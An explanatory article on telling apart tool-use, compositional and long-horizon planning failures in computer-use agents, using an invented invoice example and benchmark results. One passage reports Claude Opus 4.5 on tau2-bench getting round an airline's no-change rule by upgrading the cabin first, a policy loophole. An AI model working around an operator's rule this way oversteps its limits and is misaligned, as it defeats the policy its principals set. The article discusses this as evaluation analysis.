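# Tool use, compositional generalisation and long-horizon planning as separate failures of computer-use agents

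## What a computer-use agent does and three ways it can fail

A computer-use agent is an AI model that carries out tasks on a computer by repeatedly observing the computer's state and choosing an action. A person gives it an instruction in ordinary language, such as "file this expense claim", and the agent operates the browser, mail program or spreadsheet itself. Commercial examples include Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex. Most of these agents run on a general-purpose language model that can also interpret images.

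A computer-use agent can fail at a task because it misuses a tool, because it cannot combine skills it has separately, or because it cannot plan a long task and carry it through to the end. The result may look the same in all three cases, and a pass-or-fail score records only that the agent failed.

### The loop and the harness

Sager, Meyer and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, set out the agent's working cycle in a standard notation. At time *t* the computer is in a state *s*ₜ, which takes in every running process. The agent receives only a partial view of that state, the observation *o*ₜ. This is often a screenshot, though it can also be a text listing of the buttons and fields on the screen or the contents of a file. From the observation and the user's instruction *i* the agent picks an action *a*ₜ. In the simplest case its policy π, the rule by which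 it picks, has the form

*a*ₜ ~ π( · | *o*ₜ, *i* )

The tilde means that the agent draws its action from a probability distribution, so two runs of the same task can take different paths. The action changes the computer's state, the agent receives a new observation, and the cycle repeats until the agent has carried out the instruction or reaches a step limit.

A policy of this form has no memory, but many tasks require it. Sager and colleagues give the example of an agent that buys several items from an online shop and must remember what it has already put in the cart. Most agents therefore also use a history of earlier observations and actions. Screenshots take up a lot of room in that history, so designers shorten it by keeping the past actions and dropping the images, keeping only the last two screenshots, or substituting a written summary. Each of these methods can remove information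 that the task needs many steps later.

The harness is the software around the model that feeds it observations, offers it actions and manages its memory. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, describes how one works. After an initial set-up, the harness assembles the conversation so far and calls the model. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it and appends the result to the conversation. The harness then checks whether the conversation has grown long enough to need compacting, and repeats the loop. The loop stops when the model gives an answer instead of acting, so an agent can stop too early just because the model wrongly judges the work to be complete.

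*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) adds storing state, timing checks and recovering from failures to the harness's functions. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness and attributes its performance to the combination. Testing an agent therefore tests both together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. Even an excellent model cannot use a fact that the harness has cut from the history.

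### Three kinds of action

An agent that uses mouse and keyboard actions clicks at screen coordinates, drags, types and presses shortcuts, as a person would. This works in almost any program that has a window. It depends on grounding, which means linking an intended action to the right place on the screen, and on timing. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that even a short delay can matter, because the screen may change after the agent observes it and before it clicks. Some agents refer to a button by its identifier in the page's code instead of its coordinates, which Sager and colleagues class as a separate type of action.

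An agent can also write a command or a short program for the computer to run. One script might extract the totals from a whole folder of documents, which would otherwise take dozens of clicks. But a mistake can also have wider effects. A shell command usually gives the agent more direct control over files and networks than a click does, as Chen and colleagues observe, though it also tends to leave a clearer record.

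A tool call is a structured request, with a name and arguments, that makes a program do something for the agent. A currency converter might take an amount, a source currency and a target currency. The harness gives the model a description of the tool. The model then writes a call, the harness passes it to the program, and the program's output becomes part of the next observation. Many harnesses use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for describing tools to a model and calling them, so developers don't have to build a separate connector for every program.

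Screen actions and tool calls overlap in practice. *Agents' Last Exam* offers its agents 14 desktop actions as MCP tools, and *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) sends clicks and keystrokes through an MCP server while shell commands run on the same virtual machine. Since even a click is a tool call in such systems, a more useful distinction is whether the agent works through what the screen shows or calls a program directly. A click that misses its button is a grounding error, even if it was sent as a tool call.

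### How a test scores a run

A typical test gives the agent a task on a prepared computer, then inspects what the agent left behind. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long desktop tasks from XLANG Lab and collaborators, makes an average of about 27 such checks per task and uses them to calculate two scores. Strict completion, or binary score, is the share of tasks in which every check passes. The partial score is the weighted share of checks passed, averaged across tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* includes the partial score because strict completion gives the same zero to an agent that achieved nothing and to one that did nearly everything but missed a final verification step.

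Tests also set a step budget, the maximum number of actions or turns allowed. These two counts can differ widely because one turn can contain several actions. In *OSWorld 2.0*, where the budget is 500 steps, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task when each step held one call. When the harness allowed several calls per step, it averaged 597 calls in 161 steps. The same model's strict completion rose from 13.9% to 18.2%, a small gain of roughly five tasks out of 108, while its partial score stayed at about 49%.

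Agents now score above 80% on short desktop tasks, and Claude Fable 5 reaches 86.0% in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). Scores are lower on the hours-long tasks of *OSWorld 2.0*. The highest strict completion rate listed by Steel, a tracker of benchmark results, is 41.7%, from a run of Claude Fable 5.1 with modified tasks and grading.

### An invented example: three invoices and a spending rule

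Suppose an office worker asks an agent to find the three newest invoices in the mailbox, convert their totals to euros with a currency tool, enter them in the budget spreadsheet, and send the spreadsheet to the manager. The entries must follow the spending rule in the shared folder. The agent has not yet seen this rule, under which the team can charge only two thirds of a travel invoice to this budget. In this example, one US dollar is worth 0.90 euros and one Australian dollar is worth 0.60 euros.

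| Invoice | Total | In euros | Correct entry | Entry in the four failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationery | 100 US dollars | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Software | 200 US dollars | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Travel | 500 Australian dollars | 300 | 200 | 300 |

The task resembles a larger one in *OSWorld 2.0*, in which the agent has to file a reimbursement claim. It must follow a policy guide, gather evidence from a mailbox and a bank's website, find personal details in an older report, and react to an email that arrives while it is working.

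Four runs of the invoice task could all end with the manager receiving the same spreadsheet, with 300 in the travel row. Suppose the test makes ten equally weighted checks: three supplier names, three dates, three amounts, and whether the message reached the manager. If every run passes nine, each has a partial score of 90% but counts as a failure under strict completion. Anthropic distinguishes a run's outcome, which is the final state of the environment, from its transcript, which is the complete record of what the agent did. These four runs have the same outcome and differ only in their transcripts.

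**A bad argument.** The agent reads the spending rule first and finds the right invoices. The travel invoice shows its total as "$500", beneath an Australian address. The agent calls the currency tool and gives "$" as the source currency. The tool treats the symbol as US dollars, a default its description doesn't mention, and returns 450. No error message appears because the request was valid, even though the invoice was in Australian dollars. The agent takes two thirds of 450, as the rule requires, and enters 300.

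This is a failure of tool use. The agent chose a suitable tool and called it at a suitable moment, but with a wrong argument. Picking the wrong tool or misinterpreting a tool's reply would also be a failure of tool use.

**The wrong figure carried across.** In another run, the agent gives the tool "AUD" as the source currency and gets back 300. It has read the rule, and it uses a calculator to arrive correctly at 200. But in the spreadsheet's travel row it enters 300, the figure from the tool's reply. It handled the mailbox, tool, calculator and spreadsheet competently, but failed to carry the calculator's result into the spreadsheet.

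Compositional generalisation is success on new combinations of skills that the agent already has separately, and a composition failure is a failure to do this. A single error proves little, because an agent that is good at copying figures will still miscopy one now and then. The diagnosis also requires evidence that the agent does each part reliably alone and that it fails the combined task more often than its error rates on the parts would predict.

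In this failure, the agent follows the instruction in the order it was written. It opens the mailbox, makes three correct currency calls, copies the figures accurately into the spreadsheet as 90, 180 and 300, and sends it. It then opens the shared folder and finds the rule about travel, too late to apply it to the spreadsheet it sent.

Planning means choosing which steps to take, and in what order, before taking them. The agent did not know the rule's contents, but it knew from the instruction that a rule existed and where to find it, which was enough information to plan to check the folder before sending the message. The order mattered because the agent could not take the message back. If the last step had been to save a draft, the same poor plan would only have added a few extra actions.

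The last agent plans well but forgets a row. It opens the shared folder first and writes down the steps: enter the three converted totals, go back down the rows and reduce any that the rule covers, then send the file. But the mailbox holds dozens of messages from the same suppliers, a sign-in window interrupts the work, and the spreadsheet opens as read-only, so the agent has to make a copy. Ninety actions later, it starts going back down the rows. It checks stationery and software, which need no change, but skips travel, which should have been reduced, and sends the file.

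That is a failure of long-horizon execution, the carrying out of many dependent steps correctly, whether or not somebody supplied the plan. The agent lost track of part of the task state, which is everything it must keep up to date to finish: the constraints, the facts found, the work done and the work left. The late discovery of the rule looks similar, since it also involves a long task that went wrong towards the end. But giving both agents a correct plan at the start would help only the one that found the rule too late, because the one that forgot the row already had a correct plan.

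### Why the distinction matters for repair

The spreadsheet is wrong in each run, but the fix is different. A developer could fix the bad argument by rewriting the tool's description to specify a three-letter currency code and include a warning about the default. The agent that carried the wrong figure across can already use each program, so it needs training tasks in which one program's output feeds the next, rather than more practice in each program.

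Searching before acting would help the agent that found the rule too late. The simplest version is to look through the relevant places before doing anything irreversible. ICLR Blogposts' *Computer Use Survey* describes more elaborate versions, in which the agent considers several possible next actions, and the states they would lead to, before it picks one. The natural remedy for the forgotten row is better memory, such as a checklist of rows that the harness stores outside the conversation and shows to the model at every turn.

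Each of these remedies would do little for the other failures. A better memory would not fix a bad plan, and a clearer description of the currency tool would not make the agent deal with the shared folder earlier. Chen and colleagues argue more generally that errors of perception, decision and execution respond to different controls, and that a failure may become visible somewhere other than where it began. However, they offer a framework for sorting the literature and did not measure how much any particular repair helps.

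## How tests separate one kind of failure from another

Real transcripts are harder to interpret than those of the four invoice runs, which show plainly what went wrong. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. They found 15.3% of the verdicts wrong, either because the checker had rejected acceptable work or because the task was broken. Two AI judges labelled every run, and people reviewed every case where the judges disagreed. The judges agreed fairly well on whether a run had really failed, with a kappa of 0.71 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but less well on why the agent had failed, with a kappa of 0.41.

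Testers can change something about the task and see whether the success rate changes, or record more about each run than whether the agent succeeded.

| Design | What varies | Failure it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| One skill alone | The rest of the task is absent | Misuse of one tool or control |
| Parts against composite | Whether the parts are separate or joined | Composition, mixed with length |
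| Equal-length control | Number of applications, at the same number of steps | Composition without the effect of length |
| Matched pair | Any one feature, such as screen or tool access | Whatever that feature brings on |
| Supplied ingredient | Whether the agent receives a plan, tool or memory aid | Planning, tool choice or loss of task state |
| Subgoal scores | Nothing, but the scoring is finer | The place where the work broke down |
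| Exposure labels | Nothing, but runs are sorted by how far they got | Failing at a difficulty, as against never reaching it |
| Repeated runs | Only chance | Unreliable use of a skill, as against lack of it |

### Testing one skill alone

*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,910 small web tasks built around 97 types of interface component, such as date pickers and sliders. In one task, the agent sees three similar tables and must filter only the invoices table, by late payment and by euros, and then click "Apply". A program checks that the filters are right and that the other two tables haven't changed. People need an average of 2.7 steps per task, which leaves little to plan or remember, so a failure usually comes from handling the component itself.

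If an agent can't operate a date picker when tested on it in isolation, that is enough to explain why it fails to book a flight. But passing that test doesn't guarantee success in a longer task, and Guan and colleagues leave the link between their scores and performance on whole workflows to future work. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agent failures, reports that high accuracy on single tool calls does not predict success on multi-turn tool-use tasks.

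*Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026) reports that trained robot skills did well from a clean starting position, but the same skills stalled when they had to start from wherever the previous skill had left the robot. A computer-use agent could have the same trouble. It might fill in a fresh spreadsheet correctly but fail when a dialog box left open by the previous step covers the cells.

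### Calculating the composition gap

Suppose somebody tests the invoice agent on three parts of its job. It finds the right invoices in 95% of trials and converts their totals correctly in 90%. Given the converted totals, it fills in the spreadsheet according to the rule and sends it correctly in 90%. If success on each part is independent of success on the others, the expected rate for the whole task is

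0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.77

The composition gap is the success rate expected on a composite task, given the agent's success rates on its parts, minus the observed rate. If the expected rate is 77% and the agent completes the whole task in 50% of runs, the gap is 27 percentage points.

The parts may not be independent, since a badly scanned invoice could make all three harder. But correlation can move the expected rate only so far. The parts fail in 5%, 10% and 10% of runs. If no two failures ever fall in the same run, they spoil 25% of runs and leave 75%. If the failures overlap as much as possible, they all fall within the same 10% of runs and leave 90%. For *n* parts with success rates *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the limits are

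max(0, *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ − (*n* − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ min(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ)

An observed rate of 50% is well below 75%, so no correlation can explain it. The parts must work less well inside the composite than alone. That includes problems moving from one part to the next, such as carrying a figure from the calculator to the spreadsheet, which the separate tests may not have covered.

The limits are much less useful when a task has many unreliable parts. Guan and colleagues calculate that five interactions, each with an 80% success rate, give a "ceiling" of about 33%, but this holds only if the interactions succeed or fail independently. If they are correlated, the success rate for the whole task could be anything from 0% to 80%, so an observed rate of 20% would prove nothing about composition. The test works best on tasks with a few parts that the agent does reliably.

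The test also needs enough runs. Ten successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 30% to 70%, while 50 in 100 narrow the range to about 40% to 60%. The success rates for the parts of the task are uncertain too.

A stricter test avoids the multiplication. *One Word, Different Action* (2026), a robot benchmark, scores a joint task only if the robot has already solved every matched part. This excludes cases where the robot plainly lacked a skill. However, the robot may have solved a part once by luck, so requiring it to solve each part several times would give better evidence that it has the skill.

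### The main confound: joined tasks are longer

A composite task usually takes more steps than any of its parts, and a long task gives an agent more chances to go wrong, even within one program. In *MAS-Bench* (2025), a test of phone agents, an agent called T3A completed 51.1% of tasks within one app but 34.0% of tasks across several. The cross-app tasks were also nearly twice as long, taking people an average of 17.7 steps compared with 9.3 for the single-app tasks, so the lower score doesn't necessarily show a failure to combine apps.

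Task length, or something correlated with it, could explain a drop that large. In *APPSim-Bench* (2026), another phone benchmark, GPT-5 succeeded on 43.6% of tasks needing up to five steps, 31.4% of those needing six to ten, and 14.1% of longer ones.

The control is a task of equal length in one application. If the invoice task takes 60 actions across the mailbox, currency tool and spreadsheet, the control could be 60 actions in a spreadsheet alone, with each sheet using results from the one before. The individual steps should be about equally hard in both tasks, so they need to be tested separately too. Suppose again that the agent completes 50% of the composite runs, compared with the 77% expected from its results on the separate parts.

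- If it also completes about 50% of the control runs, length is enough to explain the gap. There is no sign of a special difficulty in combining applications.
- If it completes about 77% of the control runs, length does no harm here, and joining the applications is the problem.
- If it completes 65%, length accounts for roughly 12 points of the gap and joining for 15.
- If it completes only 35%, the control is harder than the composite, and the tester needs a better match.

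*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this design, but its language models edit data structures in text instead of operating a computer. Some tasks chain only insertions, so they test length with a single skill. Others mix insertions with deletions, which adds switching between skills. Accuracy fell as chains grew even with insertions only, because one early error can corrupt everything after it. Training on single operations helped slightly with the insertion-only chains and hardly at all with the mixed ones. This suggests that switching is itself a difficulty, though moving between two operations on one list is a much smaller change than moving from a mailbox to a spreadsheet.

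Many tests of long tasks vary length and joining together. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthen tasks in two ways. "Depth" adds necessary steps inside one task, such as extra permission checks. "Breadth" joins *k* separate tasks, and the smallest number of actions needed becomes

*H* = *H*₁ + … + *H*ₖ + ε

where *H*₁ to *H*ₖ are the numbers for the separate tasks and ε is the cost of coordination: switching between tasks and checking that one has not disturbed another. The joined task can therefore be longer than the sum of its parts. Wang and colleagues consider depth better suited to operating-system and database tasks, and breadth to web and robot tasks. In their results, web agents broke down after fewer extensions than operating-system or database agents. But since the method of lengthening goes with the type of task, that comparison can't show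 whether joining was to blame. A cleaner test would use both methods on the same type of task.

### Changing one feature at a time

The equal-length control is an attempt at a matched pair, which is two versions of a task that differ in only one feature. That feature can be something other than the number of applications. Guan and colleagues gave agents identical web tasks through different interfaces. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini succeeded on 83.1% of them when it received a screenshot with a text list of the page's elements and could pick an element by its identifier. It succeeded on only 48.9% when it received the screenshot alone and had to give coordinates. Because the goals and pages were the same, a general inability to plan such tasks can't explain the drop.

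That comparison still changes both what the model sees and how it points. An intermediate version, which replaced the text listing with numbered marks on the screenshot, helps to separate the two. GPT-5 mini could still choose elements by identifier, and it succeeded on 78.5% of tasks. Removing the text listing therefore lowered its success rate by less than 5 points, and then removing the marks and identifiers lowered it by almost 30 more. This result doesn't hold for every model, since GPT-5.4 did slightly better with coordinates (83.8%) than with the text listing (81.5%).

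### Supplying the missing ingredient

If a tester suspects that an agent lacks something, the tester can provide it and see whether the failure goes away. The repairs suggested for the invoice runs can serve as such tests. If the help makes no difference, something else must also be preventing the agent from succeeding.

*DocOS* (2026) tests for missing knowledge by giving six agents the same tasks with and without a document that explains how to do them. Most agents completed nearly every one-step task with the document, but often almost none without it. On tasks of more than four steps, nearly all the agents scored close to zero even with the document. Missing knowledge therefore explains the failures on short tasks but not those on long ones. Agents may have failed the long tasks because they planned badly, forgot what they had read or lost their place, and comparing results with and without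 the document doesn't show which.

*Atomic-to-Compositional Generalization for Mobile Agents with A New Benchmark and Scheduling System* (2025) gives agents a composite phone task that a person has already divided into parts. All the tested agents did notably better with this help. The division can help because the agent doesn't have to work out the subtasks, and also because it may have less to keep track of. Giving agents only a plan, or only a memory aid, would separate these two effects.

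Giving an agent help can also mislead the tester. A hint that contains the answer will make almost any run succeed, whatever caused the original failure. If the help is a bad plan, it can make a capable agent fail.

### Scoring subgoals and checking what the agent reached

Subgoal scores measure how much of a task an agent finished. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 1,050 tasks in seven simulated businesses. It measured task size by how much text a reference solution exchanged with its tools, which ranged from about 64,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to a million. On average, agents met 90.4% of subgoals on the smallest tasks and 46.8% on the largest.

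Meeting most subgoals also predicted success less reliably as tasks grew. Among runs that met at least 80% of their subgoals, 92.1% completed the whole task at the smallest size but only 65.7% did at the largest. In the finance tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol still met 85.8% of subgoals at the largest size but completed none of the tasks. These figures don't by themselves show a composition failure, because a run that met 80% of its subgoals may have left the rest undone.

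The social-media campaign tasks provide more direct evidence. Sometimes an agent ran a supplied script successfully and passed on its output unchanged, but the next operation rejected it, usually because of rules about earlier sources or the current load on an audience. The fault in these cases lay in how the output fitted the next step. The average rejection rate rose from 3.4% on the smallest tasks to 16.5% on the largest.

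A missed subgoal may also mean that the agent never got that far, so *OSWorld 2.0* labels whether each run handled a given challenge, failed because of it or never faced it. Suppose that 40 of 100 invoice runs get stuck at the mailbox's sign-in page, and 54 of the other 60 apply the spending rule correctly. The agent succeeds in 90% of the runs that reach the rule, but its raw score is only 54% because that score also counts the runs stuck at sign-in. If the tasks differ, the 90% may overstate how well the agent applies the rule, since the runs that get further may be on easier tasks.

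### Repeating the same task

One run can't distinguish an agent that lacks a skill from one that has it but uses it unreliably. Repeated runs can, with the help of two measures that *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) defines side by side. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. If an agent attempts a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, the estimates for that task are

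pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The benchmark then averages over tasks. With five successes in ten attempts, pass@2 is 78% and pass^2 is 22%.

Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass@10 and pass^10 scores. If one agent always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the other half, both its scores are 50%. If another has a 50% chance of success on each attempt at every task, its pass@10 is about 99.9% and its pass^10 is about 0.1%. The first agent probably lacks some skills that the failed tasks need. The second has shown that it can do nearly all the tasks, so it is more useful to investigate why it fails on about half its attempts.

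Real agents can pass a task on some attempts and fail it on others. In one test from *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, Anthropic's Opus model had eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. It fully passed 17 tasks at least once (a pass@8 of 68%) but only 6 every time (a pass^8 of 24%). *Bank-World* cautions that pass^*k* predicts the results of new attempts only if the attempts are independent and the set-up stays the same.

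Repeating a test can also correct a diagnosis. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) had 12 models carry out aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, three times each. In 30.6% of model-task pairs, the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Models often left out a required step in a failed run but carried it out in another run of the same task. For ten of the models, this was true of more than half the omitted steps. Someone who read only the failed run would have had reason to think the model didn't know the step was necessary.

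*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) changes the details of a task on each attempt instead of repeating it exactly, which tests whether an agent can handle every case of a recurring job. Its tool-calling agents never succeeded on all ten versions of a job, though they succeeded on at least one version for 33% to 55% of jobs, depending on the model. Some of those failures may have occurred because certain versions were harder, not by chance.

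### Why a task solved once fails again

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5, in a harness called Agent S3, ten times on each of 361 short desktop tasks from OSWorld, the predecessor of *OSWorld 2.0*. The agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks but all ten times on only about 36%. So it could do roughly 42% of the tasks but did not do them every time.

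The study then tested three possible causes: randomness, unclear instructions and changes of plan between runs. It ran each task three times under each condition and compared conditions task by task. If *b* tasks become solved in all three runs and *c* tasks stop being so, McNemar's test calculates

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

which ignores the tasks that did not change. A large value means that chance alone is unlikely to explain the imbalance.

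Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had three smaller models choose their words without randomness. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. All three models still solved some tasks in one run and failed them in another, so random word choice can't be the whole explanation. Small differences in the computer's behaviour remain even without it.

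For the larger models, the study changed the desktop's wallpaper, cursor size, dock position, icons and time zone, none of which should affect the task. The table includes the result and those of the other changes.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the desktop | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clarified instruction | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
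| Up to five retries, told only that it failed | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Up to five retries, told what was wrong | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |
| Clarified instruction, plan from earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| Clarified instruction, plan refined again | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

*Share of tasks solved in all three runs.*

Only Claude's drop after the cosmetic changes was statistically significant.

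Clarifying the instructions helped all three models, though for Kimi the increase in tasks solved every time was too small to be significant. One original instruction asked the agent to make Times New Roman the default font, without saying whether this meant for the open document or all future ones. An agent that guesses will pass in some runs and fail in others. Retries also helped, and they helped more when a simulated user explained what was wrong. The agent got the same number of extra attempts either way, so the added benefit must come from the explanation.

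These gains partly reflect faults in the test. An AI model wrote the clarifications after reading the checker's code. In one task the user asked for five addresses, but the checker accepted only three. After the clarification changed the number to three, the agent went from failing every run to passing every run. People corrected 25 of the clarifications, 20 that had made the task impossible and 5 that had revealed too much and made it too easy. The simulated user could also be very specific, in one case naming the exact system setting to change.

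For the smaller models, the study generated one plan per task and reused it in every run. Reusing the plan and removing random word choice together improved little on the original set-up for Qwen and UI-TARS, and somewhat more for OpenCUA. Plans based on the successes and failures of earlier runs worked better for GPT-5, which improved with each round. Kimi improved in the first round but not the second, and Claude became less reliable, then nearly recovered.

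Inconsistent planning therefore seems to be one reason GPT-5 fails tasks it can do. Claude's result is harder to interpret. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect that Claude often works by writing code, whose effects don't always show on the screen, so the model that compared the earlier runs missed part of what had happened and produced incomplete plans. If so, the experiment tested Claude with poor plans and doesn't show whether good ones would have helped.

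## Calling a tool correctly

Tool misuse is the easiest of the three failures to study in isolation, because a single call has few parts and a program can check most of them. But a call can go wrong in several ways, so the same run can pass one test and fail another that checks a different part of the call.

### One call, stage by stage

The travel invoice in the earlier example shows a total of 500 Australian dollars, which the agent needs in euros. The currency tool's description, a correct call and the result might look like this:

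```
Tool     convert_currency: converts an amount at today's rate
Needs    amount (number), from (3-letter code), to (3-letter code)
Call     convert_currency(amount = 500, from = "AUD", to = "EUR")
Result   converted = 300, rate = 0.60
```

The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) lists four things a model must do before a tool runs: understand the tool's description, decide whether it needs a tool, select one, and write a valid call with the right arguments. Longer tasks also require the model to order calls that depend on each other, read results, and recover from errors.

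| Stage | What the agent should do | A realistic mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Read the description | Notice that the tool takes three-letter codes | Sends "Australia" as the source currency |
| Decide whether to call | Call the tool, because exchange rates change | Uses an old rate from its training data |
| Select the tool | Choose `convert_currency` | Chooses `get_average_rate`, which returns last year's average |
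| Fill in the arguments | Work out from the address that "$" means Australian dollars | Sends "USD" and gets back 450 |
| Order dependent calls | Open the invoice, then convert its total | Converts a figure from the email's subject line before opening the invoice |
| Read the result | Take the converted amount, 300 | Copies the rate, 0.60, into the spreadsheet |
| Recover from an error | Correct the code after the tool rejects it | Repeats the same call, then leaves the amount in dollars |

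Some of these mistakes are much easier to notice than others. "Australia" isn't a currency code, so the tool would reject the call and the agent could try again, but the tool would accept "USD" without warning.

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of calls that depend on each other. A user wants the abstract of a research paper and the start date of the advertising campaign with the highest engagement rate. To find the campaign, the agent first searches a workspace application for the right database. It then queries that database using the identifier from the search, so it can't write the second call until it has read the first result. The agent has 12 tools for this task and needs three. One of the other nine, "retrieve a database", is easy to confuse with the "database query" tool that it needs.

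This kind of ordering belongs to tool use because the second call is impossible without the first. The invoice agent that read the spending rule too late made a planning error, because it was able to send the spreadsheet before reading the rule.

### How tests score a call

The simplest way to check an agent's tool call is to compare it with an expected one. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of tool calling, converts each call into a syntax tree, a structured breakdown of its parts. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) explains that comparing trees instead of text allows for differences in formatting and argument order but still requires each argument to have the right type. For example, the text "500" does not match if the tool expects a number. *MAVEN* (2026), a study of tool calling, warns that this method may miss errors of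 meaning.

A looser measure, Tool F1, asks only whether the agent used the right tools. Its usual form combines precision *P*, the share of the agent's tools that the task needed, with recall *R*, the share of the needed tools that the agent used:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If a task needs five tools and the agent uses three of them plus one unnecessary tool, precision (*P*) is 0.75, recall (*R*) is 0.6 and F1 is about 0.67. F1 here measures only which tools the agent uses, so an agent can score 1 even if it sends every tool the wrong arguments.

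A third method is to check what the calls changed rather than the calls themselves. In *The Tool Decathlon*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use this method for their benchmark, Toolathlon, where a script for each task inspects the applications after the agent finishes. They argue that applying fixed rules to the final state is more reliable than asking a language model to judge the run.

MCP-Atlas scores the agent's final answer, because many of its tasks ask for information and leave no change to inspect. Experts break the correct answer into separate claims, and a language model gives each claim a score *c* of 1, 0.5 or 0. For *n* claims,

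coverage = (*c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ) / *n*

and the agent passes if coverage is at least 0.75. In the advertising example, the user asks for one campaign, but three tie for first place. An agent that finds the paper and reports only one campaign might earn full marks for the two claims about the paper, nothing for the claim about the tie, and half marks for the dates and locations. Its coverage would be 3/5, or 0.6, and it would fail even if it had made every call correctly.

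These methods can disagree. Suppose a test asks only that the spreadsheet contain the travel total in euros, which is 300:

| What the agent does | Check on the calls | Check on the final state |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the expected call with the arguments in another order | Pass | Pass |
| Looks up the exchange rate and multiplies | Fail | Pass |
| Sends "USD", notices the mistake and calls again with "AUD" | Fail on the first call | Pass |
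| Makes the expected call but enters the rate, 0.60 | Pass | Fail |
| Finds no suitable tool, but calls one anyway and changes nothing, when it should have declined | Fail | Pass |

In the second and third rows, the final-state check is the better measure of whether the agent did the job, since the user gets the right number. The call check is better for finding the faulty stage. In the fourth row, the two checks together show that the agent called the tool correctly and then misread the result or copied the wrong part of it.

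Checking the answer can also miss errors, because the MCP-Atlas judge is instructed to accept any number within 5% of the expected one. An agent that used a slightly old exchange rate could pass with a figure that an accountant would reject.

### Knowing when not to call

The last row of that table requires a test of abstention, in which the model should make no call. BFCL includes tasks where none of the available tools is relevant. When2Call covers the broader question of whether the model needs a tool.

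Abstention scores mean little without scores on tasks that require a tool, because a model that never calls a tool would get every abstention task right. Bandi and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 Pro made no tool call in 40.1% of the MCP-Atlas tasks it failed, even though the tasks require outside information. It failed 55.5% of all tasks, so it failed without calling a tool on about 22% of the benchmark.

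CAR-bench, a test of tool-using assistants, scores ordinary tasks separately from "hallucination" tasks, which test whether an agent makes up something it lacks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80% of the ordinary tasks on all three attempts but only 48% of the hallucination tasks. GPT-5 solved fewer of the ordinary tasks (66%) but more of the hallucination tasks (60%). An agent that is better at completing ordinary tasks can therefore be worse at recognising when something is missing.

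Sometimes a suitable tool exists but a rule forbids its use. tau2-bench tests this with customer-service tasks. dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025) quotes Anthropic's account of an airline task in which a customer wants to change a basic economy booking. The airline doesn't allow this, so the benchmark scores a refusal as correct. Claude Opus 4.5 instead upgraded the cabin, which made the booking changeable, and then changed the flights.

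Anthropic considered this solution legitimate, although the tau2-bench section of its system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, is headed "Policy loophole discovery in agentic tasks". The agent plainly knew how to use the tools, so whether it succeeded depends on what the airline meant by its rule. If the airline wanted to sell upgrades, the agent did well, but if it wanted these bookings to stay fixed, the agent should have refused.

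### Four benchmarks and their results

BFCL began with single calls. Its third version adds multi-turn tasks, some of which leave out a function the agent needs. According to Li, Zhao and colleagues, the multi-turn part has 800 tasks, on which Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 3.8 turns of tool calling. *Beyond the Leaderboard* counts single-turn tool use among the areas where agents have made substantial progress.

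tau2-bench adds a user who can also act on the system that the agent is working with. This makes the test more realistic, because the agent has to coordinate with somebody else. It also makes failures harder to explain, as *MAVEN* notes. If the booking ends up wrong, the agent may have made a bad call or may have given the user bad instructions.

MCP-Atlas has 1,000 tasks that use 220 tools on 36 real MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools through MCP. Each task gives the agent 6 to 37 tools, 15 on average, but needs only about four. The instructions never name a tool, and 98.6% of tasks need tools from more than one server. The reference solutions average about ten calls.

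Toolathlon has 108 tasks across 32 applications and 604 tools. Its tasks are longer, taking Claude Sonnet 4 about 27 turns, and they offer more tools, with an average of 70 and a minimum of 28. Two thirds of the tasks start with realistic data in place, such as a course website with dozens of students.

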